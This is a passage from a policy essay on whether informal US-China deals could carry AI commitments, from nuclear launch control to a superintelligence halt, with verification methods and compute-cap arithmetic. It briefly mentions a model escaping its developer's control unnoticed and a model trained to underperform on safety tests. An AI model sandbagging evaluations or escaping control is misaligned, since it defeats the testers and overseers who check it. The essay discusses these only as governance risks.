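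The political declaration on military AI is more detailed. The more than 50 countries that have endorsed it promise, among other things, that senior officials will oversee the most consequential military uses and that armed forces will be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The version that the United States first proposed in February 2023 also included the broad promise of human control over nuclear weapons that the country had made with Britain and France. This was the most important clause, and the United States already followed it at home. Although the declaration was nonbinding, the clause was dropped from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

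Whether the United States signed has depended on who was president. The Biden administration signed every text in the table issued during its term. In Paris, weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign a statement that China and about 60 other signatories accepted. Britain also declined, saying the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. China's choices seem to have depended more on who led the process. In July 2026 it launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

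A binding convention on AI has so far obliged its signatories to do hardly more than nonbinding guidelines do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it on the first day. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the European Union and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. They also argue that guidelines issued by bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO have had limited practical effect because they are not binding.

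Bessent's claim is hardest to reconcile with the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. There, 35 of the 85 countries present accepted nonbinding principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined. Nine months later, according to Bessent, their presidents privately agreed on a similar principle. The two governments had turned down a written version that other governments could have held them to, and by early December neither had put its own version in writing. They may have preferred to deal with each other directly.

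## Which AI commitments an informal deal could carry

The United States and China have so far made promises about AI that require almost nothing of them. Five possible commitments, from least to most demanding, help show how much further an informal deal could go: keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, notifying each other of serious AI incidents, testing models for safety together, capping training compute, and halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks.

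An informal deal could carry the first two commitments and part of the third. It could set a compute cap only if Congress gave the president power over developers and both countries admitted inspectors. A halt would need a formal agreement, although informal steps could prepare for one.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most demanding of these commitments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

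The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Other states could join the agreement, but they would sit on the council only if it expanded.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

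Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

The draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. Governments would check compliance with the ban by interviewing scientists, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence.

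A surprise inspection of a suspected site, where these checks matter most, would need consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors would still monitor the declared sites, and both countries could keep using their satellites and spies.

### What legal form the draft assumes

The draft is a binding agreement between states. It uses "shall", sets deadlines that run from its entry into force and requires notice of withdrawal. But it has no article on ratification, so the United States could in principle approve it either as an Article II treaty or by simple majorities in both houses of Congress.

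A president could not carry out the agreement alone. Each member would have to pass any laws needed to punish people for banned research, and the commentary suggests that the US government might take control of private chips and compensate their owners. Only Congress could pass those laws and provide the money. Senators might also object that the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, which would let American and Chinese officials change the rules for American companies without going back to Congress.

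Scher and colleagues expect that several separate agreements would cover these subjects in practice. They also sketch a hypothetical path whose early stages need no treaty. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Their governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before adopting the formal agreement.

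The path starts from the weak premise that the 2024 Lima statement was an agreement "restricting AI control over nuclear weapons systems". The two readouts only affirmed a need for human control.

### Which checks exist now

Chips are easier to track than software, because a large training run needs thousands of them and only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long various checks would take to prepare for use between rival states:

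| Check | What it could establish | Time needed, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and counting chips | Declared chips are still where they should be | Under 1 year |
| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether a secret project exists | Under 1 year |
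| Re-running part of a declared computation | The chips did what their owner reported | 1–5 years |
| Matching a tested model to the one in use | The developer did not substitute another model | 1–4 years |
| Locating chips remotely by signal delay | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Secure add-ons that monitor or restrict chips | The chips obey the rules without an inspector present | 2–5 years |

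Limiting the connections between chips is one of the more promising quick methods. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a much smaller group can run a finished model. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips and install cameras to make sure nobody replaced the equipment. Each group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. However, the limits might also hamper models that process images or video, and better methods of training across distant sites could make the limits ineffective.

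Scher and Thiergart stress that access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who can read a company's code does not need a secure chip to find out what the company is doing. But the inspector could also learn the company's most valuable secrets, so governments would prefer the slower methods.

Some of the shorter estimated development times have already passed, but progress on the hardware has been slow. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in on-chip controls and still expected them to take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

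A president could test some ways of verifying compliance without a treaty by making them conditions of export licences. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are there. It argues that experience with such methods could help governments monitor a later AI agreement.

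### What a hidden data centre could do

Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, concluded that satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, because these need about 10 megawatts of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Outsiders could not rule out that a government had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. These figures are uncertain, since the 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single public analysis and intelligence agencies may do better.

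Whether a hidden site could break a cap depends on how high the cap is. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful training operations a second. The time a hidden site would need to reach a cap is therefore:

time in seconds = cap / (number of chips × 10^15)

| Cap on operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
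| 10^25 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^27 | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten found caps across this whole range in four published proposals. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the strictest cap in 12 days but would need decades to break the loosest. A loose cap is therefore easier to enforce, but it restrains less, and better algorithms would weaken it further. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^25 in four years, the length of a presidential term.

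### The five commitments compared

| Commitment | Who must act | What a breach would look like | How soon the other side could see it | Gain from cheating | What a new leader could undo | Could an informal deal carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Leaders and armed forces | Software that can order a launch | Perhaps never | Small | The policy, by secret order | Yes |
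| Notice of AI incidents | Governments and companies | Silence, or a late or partial notice | Days if the harm crosses the border, otherwise perhaps never | Modest | The channel, by ignoring it | Yes |
| Shared safety testing | Developers and government testers | Submitting a weaker model or hiding results | At release, or never for a secret model | Moderate | Foreign testers' access | In part |
| Training-compute cap | Developers, chip owners and legislators | A hidden or mislabelled training run | Days with inspectors on site, otherwise months or never | Large | The cap, unless a statute contains it | Only with a statute and inspectors |
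| Halt to superintelligence | Developers, chipmakers, researchers and most governments | A secret project or a much better algorithm | Perhaps too late | Possibly decisive | The whole halt | No |

A promise to keep nuclear launches under human control is easy to honor but hard to check. As with detargeting, inspectors could not examine the software, so evidence of a breach would most likely come from a spy or whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of agreed rules for how AI models behave, such as never taking part in a first strike, but consider the techniques immature. The promise can hold without good checks because neither country has much to gain by breaking it. A new president or general secretary could secretly reverse the policy, but doing so would take time.

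A promise to report AI incidents also suits an informal deal. Before the September 2026 summit, officials discussed early warnings of threats from AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page readout with few details. The governments could add deadlines like those in the Scher draft, which would give a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the incident was a cyberattack on the other country, that country would soon know it had not been warned. But if a model escaped its developer's control and did no visible damage, the government might say nothing to avoid embarrassment or protect a secret, or might not know because the company had not reported it. A new leader could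 also stop answering calls on the channel.

Shared safety testing could start with the many models whose weights developers have already published, since testers in either country can examine them without permission. The two governments could agree on common tests, for example of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and compare results. Testing unreleased models would be much harder. A developer could submit a weaker version, or train a model to do badly on the test. One solution is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It produces a digital fingerprint of the tested model, which testers can compare with the version in use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a determined state. Each government could also gain by studying the other's models while hiding its own best one. An informal deal could therefore cover public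 models, but a new leader could end foreign testers' access to unreleased ones at any time.

A compute cap is more difficult because both countries would have strong reason to cheat. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so one undetected training run might let China catch up or let the United States pull further ahead. Satellites could not show what a known data centre was computing, so inspectors would need access to company sites, and it is unclear whether the president can order that access under existing law. The promise between the two governments could still be nonbinding if each country wrote the cap into its own law, as bank regulators did with the Basel capital standard. Otherwise a new president could lift the cap with an announcement, and companies could start larger runs on chips they already had.

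A halt to superintelligence would require governments to control ideas as well as chips. A small team using ordinary computers might find a much more efficient training method without its government knowing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that people could use published work on verification to evade the rules. The halt would also have to cover countries outside the original deal. The temptation to seek a decisive lead would be strongest under a halt, and one new leader could end years of restraint. An informal declaration could commit both countries to negotiate a halt, but maintaining one would require binding law, intrusive inspections and agreed penalties.

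### How the limits could end

Governments would be more willing to accept a cap if they knew how it could end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a cap, and recommends a first period of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to address AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

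The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem before they agreed on limits. Finke would instead apply limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, and members would use the first period to work out when to relax them.

A member could leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke derives this period from a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could be free of the cap before the outsider was ready. If builders became faster, the notice period would have to be shorter. Scher and colleagues would instead protect the remaining members by requiring 12 months'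 notice and making the departing country give up its large chip clusters.

An executive deal could use most of Finke's terms. Finke already assumes that members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since none could shut down another's chips. A nonbinding text could specify the five-year period, the extension and the notice period. But a president could leave overnight without breaking any legal duty, and the five years would include at least one US presidential election. Congress would also have to fund the American share of the new organisation's budget.

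Shorter periods might therefore work better. A compute cap could be renewed every two years, like the executive agreements on the US maritime boundary with Cuba. Each renewal would let negotiators lower the cap as algorithms improved, and a new president would soon have to take a public position on it. But as with the 1958 test moratorium, developers who expected the cap to end could prepare to exceed it.

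### Whether to start with an informal deal

Supporters of informal first steps argue that delay makes every later agreement harder. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread to more places, and think governments may start building large secret data centres, which they probably have not done yet. Two leaders could agree within weeks to exchange lists of large data centres, and could revise a loose promise as training methods changed. Trial inspections would teach both sides which checks work before either depended on them.

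Critics answer that a weak promise can make people feel safer than they are, as Clinton's assurances about detargeted missiles may have done. A president could present an incident channel as proof that the danger from AI was under control while companies trained ever larger models. The two governments could reduce this risk by publishing the deal's text, listing what it does not cover and reporting whether each side has kept its promises. They would have to agree to this at the start, when a vague statement would be easier for both.

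An informal deal gives the president no new power over companies, so it could not impose an immediate compute cap unless they consented. It could still include promises that governments can carry out themselves. A first deal could cover government data centres and invite companies to join trial inspections. American officials would then have practical evidence to show Congress when they asked for a law covering everyone else.

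The hardest objection to answer is that an informal deal could use up the political opportunity for a treaty. A serious AI accident might briefly persuade voters and senators to accept strict limits, and a joint statement could satisfy them before anything had changed. Climate experiments by Tingley and Tomz give this objection some support, since a weak pledge reduced the share of people who preferred deeper cuts. The historical evidence is less clear, since the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 came before a treaty, but the promises to respect SALT II never led to its ratification. Supporters of informal deals can reply that there is no opportunity to lose when a treaty has no chance in the Senate, though that reply would be weaker just after an accident.

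A deal that expires unless legislatures approve it could meet part of this objection. For example, the two presidents could agree to a loose 18-month cap, apply it first to companies that accept it voluntarily, and begin inspections. The cap would end unless Congress had passed a law to enforce it and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress had approved it. Nixon and Brezhnev did something similar in 1972, when their governments observed the SALT limits while Congress considered them. The deadline would force legislators to decide, and they would have some evidence of whether China had complied.

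A drawback of this design is that opponents could end the deal by delaying a bill until the deadline passed, whereas the 2015 law on the Iran deal required them to find the votes to stop it. Chinese officials who expected the deal to lapse would have less reason to comply in the meantime. Negotiators could limit the damage by applying the deadline only to the cap. The incident channel and the shared tests of public models need no new law, so they could continue even if Congress let the cap expire.
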